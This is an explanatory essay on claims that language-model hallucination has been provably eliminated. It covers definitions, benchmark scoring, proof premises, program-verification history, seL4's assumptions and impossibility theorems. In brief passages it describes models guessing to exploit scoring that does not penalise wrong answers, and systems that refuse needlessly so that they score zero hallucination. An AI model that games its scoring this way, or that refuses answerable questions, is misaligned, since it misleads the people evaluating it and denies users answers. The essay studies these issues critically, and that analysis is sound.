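# Claims of provably solved hallucination: what a proof would need to show, and why internal metrics and rule-based gates fall short

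## The claim, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It sometimes produces a statement that is false or unsupported by its input, in the same confident tone as the rest of the answer. Researchers and vendors call this a hallucination. It does most harm where people act on an answer without checking it, as they may in law, medicine or insurance. Several companies and preprints (papers posted before peer review) now announce systems that don't hallucinate.

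Claims to have solved hallucination are often worded in absolute terms. Wood and Forbes (2024) report in *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo* that their method, Acurai, achieves "100% hallucination-free responses". Zowie, a vendor of customer-service software, describes a design "structurally incapable of hallucinating" in *What is Zero Hallucination Architecture*. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) offer a "necessary and sufficient solution" for domains with structured knowledge in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) title their paper *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, but they concede in the text that the model can still hallucinate and rely on the surrounding system to catch it.

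These authors do not all mean the same thing by hallucination, so a reader needs to know which meaning each one uses before judging the claim. Wood and Forbes count any departure from the passages that the model received. Zowie's phrase covers the execution of business processes such as refunds, which ordinary program code carries out; for answers that the language model draws from a knowledge base, the same page gives 98 percent accuracy. *Hallucination-Free AI*, a glossary entry from Kognitos, another automation vendor, defines the term to mean that every executed step follows the defined business rule, so correctly executing a bad rule would qualify. Ackermann and Emanuilov restrict themselves to facts that a structured database can express, and their evaluation assumes that the software that extracts claims from the text makes no errors. Răduță and colleagues define hallucination as output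 that is "simply not true" in their abstract, but as text "not supported by any source" in their introduction.

### How fluent falsehoods arise

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks either the most probable token or one at random, weighted by the probabilities, then appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text become more probable.

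No step in this loop looks up a fact. When the training text repeats a fact often, the true continuation is usually also the probable one. If the text mentions a fact only once, or the fact is newer than the text, the model still has strong statistics about form and so predicts a date after "she was born on". Some date will be the most probable, and the sentence will read just as smoothly whether that date is right or wrong.

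The way developers test models adds to the problem. Ordinary tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work by Kalai and colleagues in arguing that hallucination persists partly because of such scoring. Abstention, or declining to answer, avoids guessing but reduces coverage, the share of questions that a system answers.

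Many developers also stop relying on information stored in the model's parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first fetches documents that seem relevant to the question, from an encyclopedia or a company's files for example, and adds them to the model's input for it to quote or paraphrase. Ackermann and Emanuilov found that this raised accuracy in their own experiments from 50.1% to 89.5%. Errors remain because, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, a model may misread what it receives. In an example from Wood and Forbes, GPT-3.5 Turbo received plain statements about calcium, including its melting and boiling points, and an instruction to extract all facts about magnesium. It attributed the calcium facts to magnesium.

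### Factuality and faithfulness

An output is *factual* if every statement in it is true of the world when the system makes it. It is *faithful* if every statement follows from the documents in the system's input, whether or not those documents are true. Under the factuality standard, a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. Under the faithfulness standard, it is a statement the documents don't support, either because they contradict it or because they don't address it.

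The magnesium answer is both false and unfaithful, but an answer can have either fault without the other. A program with no language model that copies out the stored sentence most similar to the question is faithful by design, but if the stored sentences are false, every answer will be too. And if a model ignored the documents in its input and answered correctly from memory about matters they never mention, a faithfulness test would mark every answer as a hallucination.

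Wood and Forbes explain the difference between faithfulness and correctness, then say that they use "accurate" and "faithful" interchangeably, because a car company may want its chatbot to repeat documents that call its cars "the best". That is a sensible product requirement, but it means that their "100%" measures faithfulness. They also limit the result to systems that give the model factual passages. Acurai does not ensure that those passages are true, so someone else has to.

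Researchers have not agreed on a meaning either. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, recount that early work on text generation used the word for departures from a given source. As general-purpose chatbots spread, other researchers extended it to falsehoods about the world, and some to conflicts with instructions or with logic. Researchers also disagree about whether a hedged error counts, such as when a model writes "I am not sure, but perhaps 1897" and the year is wrong. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word for confident errors. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that the field should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had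 done so in their own work.

Their labelling rule shows how much a hallucination count can depend on the details of the definition. They put each question to a model in its original form, then again with paraphrases, altered instructions and different sampling settings. If the original answer is not right but some variant gets a right one, they count a hallucination and call it a semantic illusion. If no variant gets a right answer and none draws an expression of doubt, they count a hallucination and call it a confabulation. But if no variant gets a right answer and at least one draws "I don't know", they leave the question out of the hallucination count. Read literally, the rule can exclude a confident falsehood given to a user because some other wording would have drawn an admission of ignorance. It can also count an original reply of "I don't know" as a hallucination if a variant gets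 the right answer. The labels stabilise at about ten paraphrases, and the rule suits their purpose of finding out whether the model can reach the relevant knowledge, but it would be misleading as a count of the falsehoods that reached users.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that anyone claiming a hallucination has occurred should first name a reference world, the inputs visible to the model and a conflict policy, which is a rule for what prevails when sources disagree. The reference world is the actual world for factuality and the documents for faithfulness. The conflict policy matters when the documents contradict themselves. Wood and Forbes quote a test passage that opens with "No state minimum wage law" and ends by reporting that 29 American states have a minimum wage above the federal one. An answer that repeats either half is supported by that half and contradicted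 by the other, so without a stated policy there is no fact of the matter about whether the answer is faithful.

### Six hard cases

The table below applies both definitions to an invented assistant that answers visitors' questions from a museum's leaflet.

| Case | Example | Factuality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary of a false source | The leaflet misprints the founding year, and the assistant repeats it | Fails | Passes |
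| True guess without support | The leaflet names no architect; the assistant supplies the right name | Passes | Fails |
| Fact gone out of date | The leaflet gives last year's ticket price, and the assistant presents it as today's | Fails | Passes if the leaflet carries no date |
| Misleading omission | Asked about a visit in March, the assistant gives the usual opening hours and leaves out the leaflet's notice of a closure in March | Passes, statement by statement | Passes, statement by statement |
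| Real citation that does not support the sentence | The assistant states the true size of the coin collection and cites a catalogue that lists only paintings | The figure passes; the implied claim that the catalogue contains it fails | Fails against the catalogue |
| Needless refusal | The leaflet prints the telephone number, and the assistant answers "I don't know" | Passes, since it asserts nothing about the museum | Passes, for the same reason |

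The definitions give opposite verdicts on the misprint and the lucky guess, but the old ticket price is less clear. If the leaflet bears last year's date, it supports only a statement about last year's price, and an assistant that drops the date has gone beyond its source. A specification, meaning the exact statement of which outputs are acceptable for each input, would have to include a rule for whether undated present-tense sentences count as statements about today.

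Bad citations are a practical worry in legal work. In a Stanford evaluation cited by Răduță and colleagues, legal research tools that vendors marketed as hallucination-free still fabricated citations and misstated what courts had held. A lawyer who checks only that the cited case exists would catch the fabricated citations but miss the misstated holdings. A faithfulness test has the same weakness if it compares each sentence with everything the system retrieved rather than with the document the sentence cites.

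Both definitions miss the omitted closure notice, which could send a visitor on a wasted journey. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) examines how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions in systems that turn data into prose. Van Deemter proposes a synthesis of these classifications based on logic, and finds limitations in all current thinking about hallucination. Both faults can be defined by entailment, since an output adds nothing if the source entails it and omits nothing if it entails the source. Faithfulness tests only whether the source entails the output, so an empty page passes. Requiring entailment in both directions would fail every useful summary. A definition therefore needs to list, for each kind of question, the facts an answer must include, and neither definition does.

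The refusal passes for the same reason as the empty page. Its fault is poor coverage, so if a claim of zero hallucination comes without a coverage figure, the system may almost never answer. The wording of a refusal also matters. "I don't know" asserts nothing about the museum, but "The leaflet does not give a telephone number" is a statement, and here it is both false and contrary to the document.

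A pass-or-fail verdict also hides how much an error matters. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of software that summarizes a consultation between doctor and patient. Falsely writing that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while falsely writing that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. If a system halved its error count by removing only harmless errors, the lower count would greatly overstate the improvement.

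### What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination rate depends on its denominator as well as on the definition of hallucination. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows how much the choice of denominator can change the rate. In the original version, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, the model receives no documents or tools and is told to answer only if confident. A second language model then compares each answer with a reference answer and classifies it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

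Artificial Analysis publishes three numbers from these classes. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, per hundred questions. The hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines explicitly, is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate counts only the questions that the model did not get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them. This is a reasonable way to measure a tendency to bluff, but it does not give the chance that an answer is false. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions that the model did not get right gives the number of wrong answers per hundred questions. The table does this for four real models and two imaginary ones. Some entries are calculated from rounded published figures, so they may be off by one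 or so, and rows may not add up to exactly 100.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Partial or unanswered per 100 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (version 1) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| GPT-5, high effort (version 1) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (version 1.1) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (version 1.1) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
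| Imaginary: answers everything, errs once | 99 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Imaginary: declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, but Haiku's hallucination rate is 26% and Fable's is 69%. The models were tested on different questions, so the comparison illustrates the formula and does not rank them. Fable attempted at least 90 of every hundred questions and got between 22% and 24% of its attempts wrong, depending on how many of the remaining ten were partial answers, so the 69% should not be read as the share of its answers that were false.

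A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while a program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. For the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists a lowest rate of 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. This means that about 99% of the responses it didn't get correct were partial answers or abstentions.

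The net score is harder to game this way. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a model with probability q of being right gains 2q − 1 on average by answering, which is positive only when q exceeds one half. A model that never answers still scores 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested in November 2025.

That ranking also shows how quickly scores have risen. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 44 on the same version of the test. Version 1.1, from October 2026, is harder. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company filtered out saturated questions, corrected faulty ones and cut the set from 6,000 to 3,000. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this version with 54, ahead of Claude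 Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

A different model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Since Argon does not have one of the top three net scores, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, with only two to four wrong answers per hundred questions. That is an excellent trade for some uses. But the rate is still not zero, and it describes recall from memory. The same model might do better or worse with good documents in its input.

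The unit of counting matters as much as the denominator. Some evaluation tools, including the RAGAS framework that Răduță and colleagues draw on, split an answer into atomic claims and check each one, while others judge the whole answer at once. A report with one false statement out of 50 has an error rate of 2% by statement and 100% by report. If each statement independently had a 1% chance of being false, about 39% of 50-statement reports would contain at least one falsehood (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). Artificial Analysis scores each task as a whole in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. Judges compare each document the model drafts with the source files, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. "Hallucination" in that benchmark means a failure of faithfulness, whereas in AA-Omniscience, also from Artificial Analysis, it means a wrong answer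 about the world.

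## What a proof would have to contain

"Our system does not hallucinate" is too vague to prove. Written as a formula, the claim becomes

for every x in D and every run r: S(x, r) ∈ V(x) ∪ {⊥}.

Here x is an input, and D, the domain, is the set of inputs that the claim covers. S is the system, and S(x, r) is its output for input x on run r. A run fixes everything that can vary when the system receives the same input twice, such as the random choice of tokens. V(x) is the set of acceptable answers to x, so V is the specification. The symbol ⊥ stands for an abstention. The claim is that, for every input in D and on every run, the system either gives an acceptable answer or abstains.

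The notation leaves several choices open. In a conversation, x has to include the earlier messages, because the acceptable answers to "And in winter?" depend on them. Under the factuality standard, x also needs a date, because facts such as prices change. Under the faithfulness standard, V depends on the documents. If they are part of x, the retrieval software falls outside S, and the theorem covers only what the model does with the passages it receives. If they are inside S, the proof has to cover retrieval too. The proof must also list the outputs that count as ⊥, excluding refusals that assert something, such as "The contract contains no such clause".

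### Six premises

D, V and S are mathematical objects, but customers care about real questions, real falsehoods and deployed software. Getting from the formula to the advertised claim requires six premises.

1. Definition: V captures what people mean by hallucination, so no answer in V(x) is one.
2. Domain: D covers the inputs that the system meets in use.
3. System: the mathematical model of S describes the deployed system, including its retrieval software and its exact version.
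4. Sources: the assumptions about sources hold, for example that a database is true and up to date.
5. Derivation: the formula really does follow from the stated assumptions.
6. Coverage: the system answers enough questions for the result to matter.

The claims already described depend on different premises. Kognitos relies on its definition, Zowie on a narrow domain, Ackermann and Emanuilov on their system's error-free claim extractor, and Wood and Forbes on the sources.

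Derivations can also be wrong. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) collects examples from mathematics. One is Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map, which stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.

Coverage is a frequency that someone has to measure on real traffic. Unlike the other premises, it cannot be derived from the formula. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. By abstaining more, the newer model made about two thirds fewer errors and still gave almost as many right answers. But it answered only 48% of the questions, and more than half of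 those answers were wrong (26/48 ≈ 54%).

### Three toy systems

A program that prints "I don't know" in response to every input always outputs ⊥, so the formula holds for every possible D and V, and the proof takes one line. The program needs no sources and never hallucinates under any definition in this field, but it is useless because its coverage is zero.

A specification can also make the formula trivial. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, points out that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single inference proves any program correct. The same happens here if V(x) contains every possible text. A claim of provable zero hallucination is therefore uninformative until its author shows that V excludes the falsehoods people worry about and that the system often answers.

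The second toy system is a program that looks up capitals in a table with one row per country. If the input exactly matches "What is the capital of France?", or the same question about another country in the table, the program prints the stored name. Otherwise it abstains. The proof has two cases. When the input matches row c, the output is the stored entry T(c), which is in V(x) by the source premise. When nothing matches, the output is ⊥. D can therefore be the set of all possible inputs.

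This is a real guarantee, but it depends on facts outside the proof. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022, so a table compiled between those dates is now out of date. Bolivia has a constitutional capital, Sucre, and a seat of government, La Paz, so V must specify which names count. A user in Atlanta who types "What is the capital of Georgia?" may mean the American state, but the program will answer "Tbilisi". Coverage is also limited, because "whats the capital of france" matches no row.

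In the third system, the program looks up the entry as before but passes it to a language model, which writes a friendly sentence around it. The output is M(c, T(c), r), where M is the language model. The two-case proof fails at the first case because the source premise places "Paris" in V(x), but no premise places the model's sentence there. The model might write that Paris has been the capital without interruption since the Middle Ages, which is false. Finishing the proof would require showing that M(c, T(c), r) is acceptable for every country and every run, which is the original problem on a smaller domain.

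An author could assume that the model only restates the entry. The derivation would then be valid, but the system premise would be unproven, because nobody has established that the deployed model behaves that way. With random sampling, the assumption is strictly false for the usual design. The function that turns the model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, some possible run would produce a false sentence.

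If the software always picks the most probable token and the computation is exactly repeatable, each question always produces the same answer. A person could then check all of the roughly 200 possible sentences, and this would be a valid proof by exhaustion. The proof would no longer hold once the vendor changed the model or the instruction, and the method cannot work for a domain of open-ended questions.

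| Premise | Always abstains | Table of capitals | Table with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Holds for any V | Holds once V settles cases such as Bolivia and Georgia | V must also judge everything else in the sentence |
| Domain | Holds for all inputs | Holds for all inputs, since the program abstains on unmatched ones | Same as the table |
| System | Holds if the computer runs the program correctly | Holds if the computer also has the intended table | Unproven, because it needs a description of what the model writes on every run |
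| Sources | None needed | Every entry must be true today | Same, and the model may add claims from no source at all |
| Derivation | One line | Two cases | Incomplete unless the author assumes that the model behaves |
| Coverage | Zero | Good for exact questions, poor for free wording | Same as the table |

Most commercial products resemble the third system. They combine a component that programmers can reason about with a language model that writes the final text, and a proof about the first component does not extend to the text.

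### Four strengths of claim

People use "guaranteed" and "proven" for claims about all cases, some cases or a proportion of cases.

| Strength | What it states | Effect of one new false answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | For every x in D and every r, S(x, r) ∈ V(x) ∪ {⊥} | Refutes the claim if x is in D |
| All cases under a condition | For every x in D and every r, if A(x, r) holds, then S(x, r) ∈ V(x) ∪ {⊥} | Refutes the claim only if x is in D and A held |
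| Bounded error rate | For x drawn from a stated distribution, the probability that S(x, r) lies outside V(x) ∪ {⊥} is at most ε | Consistent with the claim if ε is above zero |
| Observed rate | In a sample of n outputs, k lay outside V(x) ∪ {⊥} | None, since the claim concerns only the sample |

A claim about all cases implies the others, because the condition becomes unnecessary, ε can be zero, and a correctly marked sample from D will contain no errors. None of the other claims implies it without further assumptions. If a company tests its system on 1,000 questions, finds no errors and announces that the system cannot hallucinate, it has moved from the weakest kind of claim to the strongest.

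In a conditional claim, the condition deserves as much attention as the conclusion. A proof that the answer is true if the retrieved passages are true would be useful, because a company can check its passages. But every system satisfies the claim that its answer is true if the model adds nothing false, so proving that claim would not show that a particular system is reliable.

Advocates of formal guarantees for AI draw similar distinctions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on systems that are certain to meet their specification, and on systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, separates three kinds of proof. The first shows that a statement is true, for example that two subsystems never operate at the same time. The second sets a firm limit on a probability,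 such as a chance of at most 1% that a component exceeds 15°C. The third shows only that an estimate approaches the right value as the computation runs longer, and Ammann accepts that nobody can fully trust such an estimate when the computation stops. Similarly, a proof that a vendor's error rate "converges to zero" would put no limit on the error rate of the product on sale today.

### The debate over program verification

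The system premise is the hardest of the six to establish for a language model. Computer scientists argued about its counterpart for ordinary software long before chatbots existed. Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) dates the practice to 1948, when Alan Turing proved a small program correct. By the 1970s, some researchers hoped to prove large systems correct too.

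De Millo and colleagues thought this hope mistaken. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, rework it and use the result elsewhere, and that nobody would do that for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They predicted that an automatic verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for a complex real program. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied the same year in a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on the letter, he wrote that they had made some excellent observations, but objected that they had contrasted sensible engineering without verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

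The operating-system proof described below shows that the prediction was wrong, and software can now check proofs that no human would want to read. Three of their other arguments apply directly to hallucination.

People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, but the program and its specification are formal. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that the step of translating the informal idea into formal terms must itself be informal. The definition premise involves the same step. A mathematician can prove that outputs belong to V, but deciding whether V matches what a patient or a judge would call a false statement requires argument and evidence.

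They also argued that a proof of agreement between program and specification has value only if people derive the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, engineers change either the program or the specification to match the other. The same problem can affect a hallucination claim. Suppose a system keeps giving last year's prices, and its developers redefine an acceptable answer as one that was true at any time in the past two years. The proof might then succeed even though users still get last year's prices.

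Third, they saw no reason to expect a verification to carry over to a program that differs by a single line. Engineers have since found ways to reuse parts of proofs, but a vendor that replaces its language model or rebuilds its document index has a different S, and still needs to show that the old proof applies to it.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988, reprinted in 2001). A mathematician can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can know how it behaves only through experience, which leaves some uncertainty. He concluded that no proof could guarantee what a running program will do.

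Ten verification researchers answered in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a goal that nobody held, since their own literature carefully set out the limits of proof, and called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that he had found this goal in the writings of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive. In a later online exchange, he insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

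The logician Jon Barwise addressed the quarrel in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He argued that every theorem of applied mathematics is about a mathematical model, and is informative about the world to the extent that the model fits it. He called the failure to distinguish the model from the world the "Fallacy of Identification". Barwise thought Fetzer was right about the limits of proof but far too pessimistic about its usefulness, because people design computers to behave like their mathematical descriptions, so the models fit better than in most sciences.

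Barwise also distinguished a correct program, which carries out the intended algorithm, from a correct computer system, which does the job people want done where they use it. Proving a system correct therefore also requires a model of its surroundings and users. He thought this was much harder than proving a program correct, and he attributed many supposed program errors to situations the designers had not foreseen.

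Barwise's article contains an example of a strong claim losing one of its conditions. He quoted Hoare as writing that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of executing it. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to say that the quotation had dropped Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the sentence is ambiguous even with those words, because "environment" can mean the physical setting in which a program runs or a mathematical model of that setting.

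The fit that reassured Barwise helps less than one might expect with language models. A mathematician can write a model down exactly, as a function with billions of parameters, but it is hard to derive anything about truth from that function because no part of it is a rule for when to assert a fact. A developer who wants a proof usually has to replace the function with a simpler description, such as "the model repeats what the passage states", and the deployed model may not fit that description.

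### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the program code does what the specification requires, which makes it a good standard for what "proven" can mean in software. They also publish a list of everything the proof takes for granted, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

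The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly language on ARM processors are correct, with a similar amount on other processors. It leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code, so it applies only once the kernel has loaded correctly. It also assumes that the processor works as the formal model describes, that the low-level code manages the processor's caches properly, and that any device that can write directly to memory is absent or behaves correctly. A faulty driver for such a device could overwrite the kernel, and the proof would then not apply.

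The developers are unusually candid about how they handled virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's data. They worked out the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and proved that the kernel meets them. But the proof-checking software cannot check whether the list of conditions is complete, so readers have to trust the developers on that point.

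One proof that secrets do not leak between programs assumes that its hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. This assumption is known to be false, because real hardware has other channels, such as the time an operation takes. The theorem remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. Hallucination proofs that work on extracted claims have a similar limit. If software splits an answer into claims and proves that a database supports each one, the result covers only the claims the software found. It does not cover a falsehood that the answer implies, or one in a sentence the software skipped.

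Further work has removed the need for some assumptions. On supported processors, an automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 project warns that not every proven property is available on every platform and configuration, and it publishes a list of verified configurations. A company that claimed proven factuality could likewise name the model version, document index and settings its proof covers.

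The developers consider the list a strength of their method, because a user can examine a few small assumptions instead of trusting many thousands of lines of code. They advise people who doubt the result to worry about these assumptions before the logic or the proof checker. They add that a cosmic ray can alter the memory even if the code is perfect, and that no proof gives an absolute guarantee about the physical world.

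### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and co-authors including Ammann, proposed applying this style of assurance to advanced AI. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

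For hallucination, the specification would be V and the verifier would supply the derivation. The world model would have to determine which statements about the system's subject are true, as the table of capitals does in the third toy system.

Andrew Dickson objects to the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Ammann quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where the proof covered the internal workings of the onboard software but not the landing itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one proposal would need something like a thousand years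 of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

Ammann concedes that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect. She answers that a model can leave things open without being wrong. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its exact value. If the real temperature stays below 50, every safety conclusion that relies only on that limit is correct. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. She would add a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge.

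Overapproximation can also be applied to factual questions. Let W be a set of possible worlds, meaning complete descriptions of how things might be, and let the system give an answer only if it is true in all of them. If the actual world is in W, every answer the system gives is true. For example, if a museum's assistant has a price list from January, W would include worlds where the price has since changed. The assistant could then state the January price but not today's. W must include every world that might be the actual one, which is a weaker requirement than a complete and exact description of the world.

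A larger W is more likely to include the actual world, but it reduces coverage because fewer statements are true in every world it contains. If W contains every conceivable world, the system can give almost no factual answers. The designer still has to justify leaving worlds out of W, which is a milder form of Dickson's objection. Monitoring helps less here than with machinery, because a thermometer shows within seconds that a temperature prediction was wrong, but no instrument detects when a chatbot gives the wrong date for a treaty.

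Ammann's case is therefore strongest for narrow systems in which engineers can bound the relevant quantities and measure them while the system runs. She presents the approach as worth serious investment but does not claim it is certain to succeed. For a chatbot that answers open questions, nobody yet has a world model both broad enough to be useful and dependable enough to support a proof.

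## Whether the impossibility theorems rule the claim out

Some critics would skip checking the six premises because, they argue, mathematicians have already proved hallucination inevitable. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, trace this argument from research papers to an online encyclopedia and an article by a journalist who concluded that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

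Several theorems show that hallucination cannot be eliminated, given certain assumptions about the system, the questions it has to answer and the meaning of hallucination. A theorem cannot refute a vendor's claim if one of its assumptions does not hold for the vendor's product.

### A function built to defeat a list of models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, represent the world as a mathematical function f. For any string of text s, f(s) is the only correct output. They require f to be computable, meaning that some program can work out f(s) for any s. They also treat a language model as a program that takes a string, always finishes and returns a string. Training on more and more correct input-output pairs produces a series of versions of the model. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every version gives a wrong output for at least one string.

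This definition is much stricter than factuality or faithfulness. A single mismatch with f among infinitely many questions is enough for a model to count as hallucinating. Because V(x) has exactly one member, a correct answer in different words is a mismatch, and so is "I don't know" unless f gives that output.

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Given a list of models, it constructs an f that they all get wrong. Here is an invented example with three models and three questions, using single digits as answers.

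| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 5 | **7** | 2 |
| Model C | 5 | 8 | **2** |
| Correct answer, f | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Each correct answer is the bold entry above it plus one. Model A therefore gets question 1 wrong, B gets question 2 wrong and C gets question 3 wrong. A fourth model that answered 5, 8 and 3 would get all three right. But the real proof has infinitely many questions, including a fourth on which f differs from the fourth model's answer.

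The full list contains every version of every model in a set that a program can enumerate. According to Xu and colleagues, all existing models belong to such a set because their running time grows at most polynomially with input length. Further training does not help, since each version has its own row, and the rows are ordered so that a version's training data excludes the question used against it.

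With a small change, the argument makes every model wrong infinitely often. On the nth question, f must now differ from the answers of the first n models. The table already meets this condition, since Model A is wrong on all three questions, Model B on the last two and Model C on the last. Xu and colleagues then apply the argument to a list containing a single model, and conclude that for every computable model there is some computable f on which it fails.

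The result holds only for "some f" because the proof defines the correct answers based on the models' answers. It therefore does not show that a model fails on the particular f that people care about, such as the capitals of countries. If a domain has finitely many questions, a program that memorises each question with its correct answer will match any f once it has seen every pair. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. That may be true of an unrestricted problem-solver, but it does not follow for a particular task.

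Xu and colleagues name some tasks that no model with polynomial running time can complete. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The list has 2^n entries, more than 10^18 for n = 60, so no such model can write it all out once n is large enough, although it could say that the list is too long. Looking up a birthday, however, needs almost no computation, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't account for errors on problems within a model's computing ability. Most of the falsehoods that worry users are errors on such problems.

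### The exemption for outside knowledge

*Hallucination is Inevitable* states in its discussion that its theorem about individual models does not apply when a model receives information about f from a database or search engine as well as from training examples. Xu and colleagues call this a potentially effective remedy but leave open whether it works at the scale of real tasks. They also allow for refusals. A model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, but if it answers at least one question outside its training data, it will be wrong in some formal world.

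The exemption for databases covers only the answers that the database settles, not anything the model adds. A model joined to a fixed database is still a program, so the diagonal argument still produces an f that it gets wrong. But if the program only repeats database entries or abstains, any f that makes one of its answers wrong must contradict the database. The source premise, that the database is true, excludes such an f.

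Xu and colleagues' claim about safety goes further than their theorem. They call it a direct corollary that nobody can use language models automatically for safety-critical decisions without external aids such as knowledge bases and human control. This may be good advice, but a theorem about some unspecified function f cannot show which decisions a model would get wrong.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

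Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single assignment of correct answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often. They argue that this doesn't matter in practice because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that question number i is asked with probability 1/2^i. A system that answers the first 20 questions correctly and every later one incorrectly makes infinitely many errors, but users would see an error less than once in a million questions.

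Their main theorem is that some training method can push the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are. It assumes that the correct answers don't change over time, that the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions, that every training answer is acceptable, and that there is enough data. To determine in advance how much data is enough, the developer also needs an upper limit on how often long questions occur.

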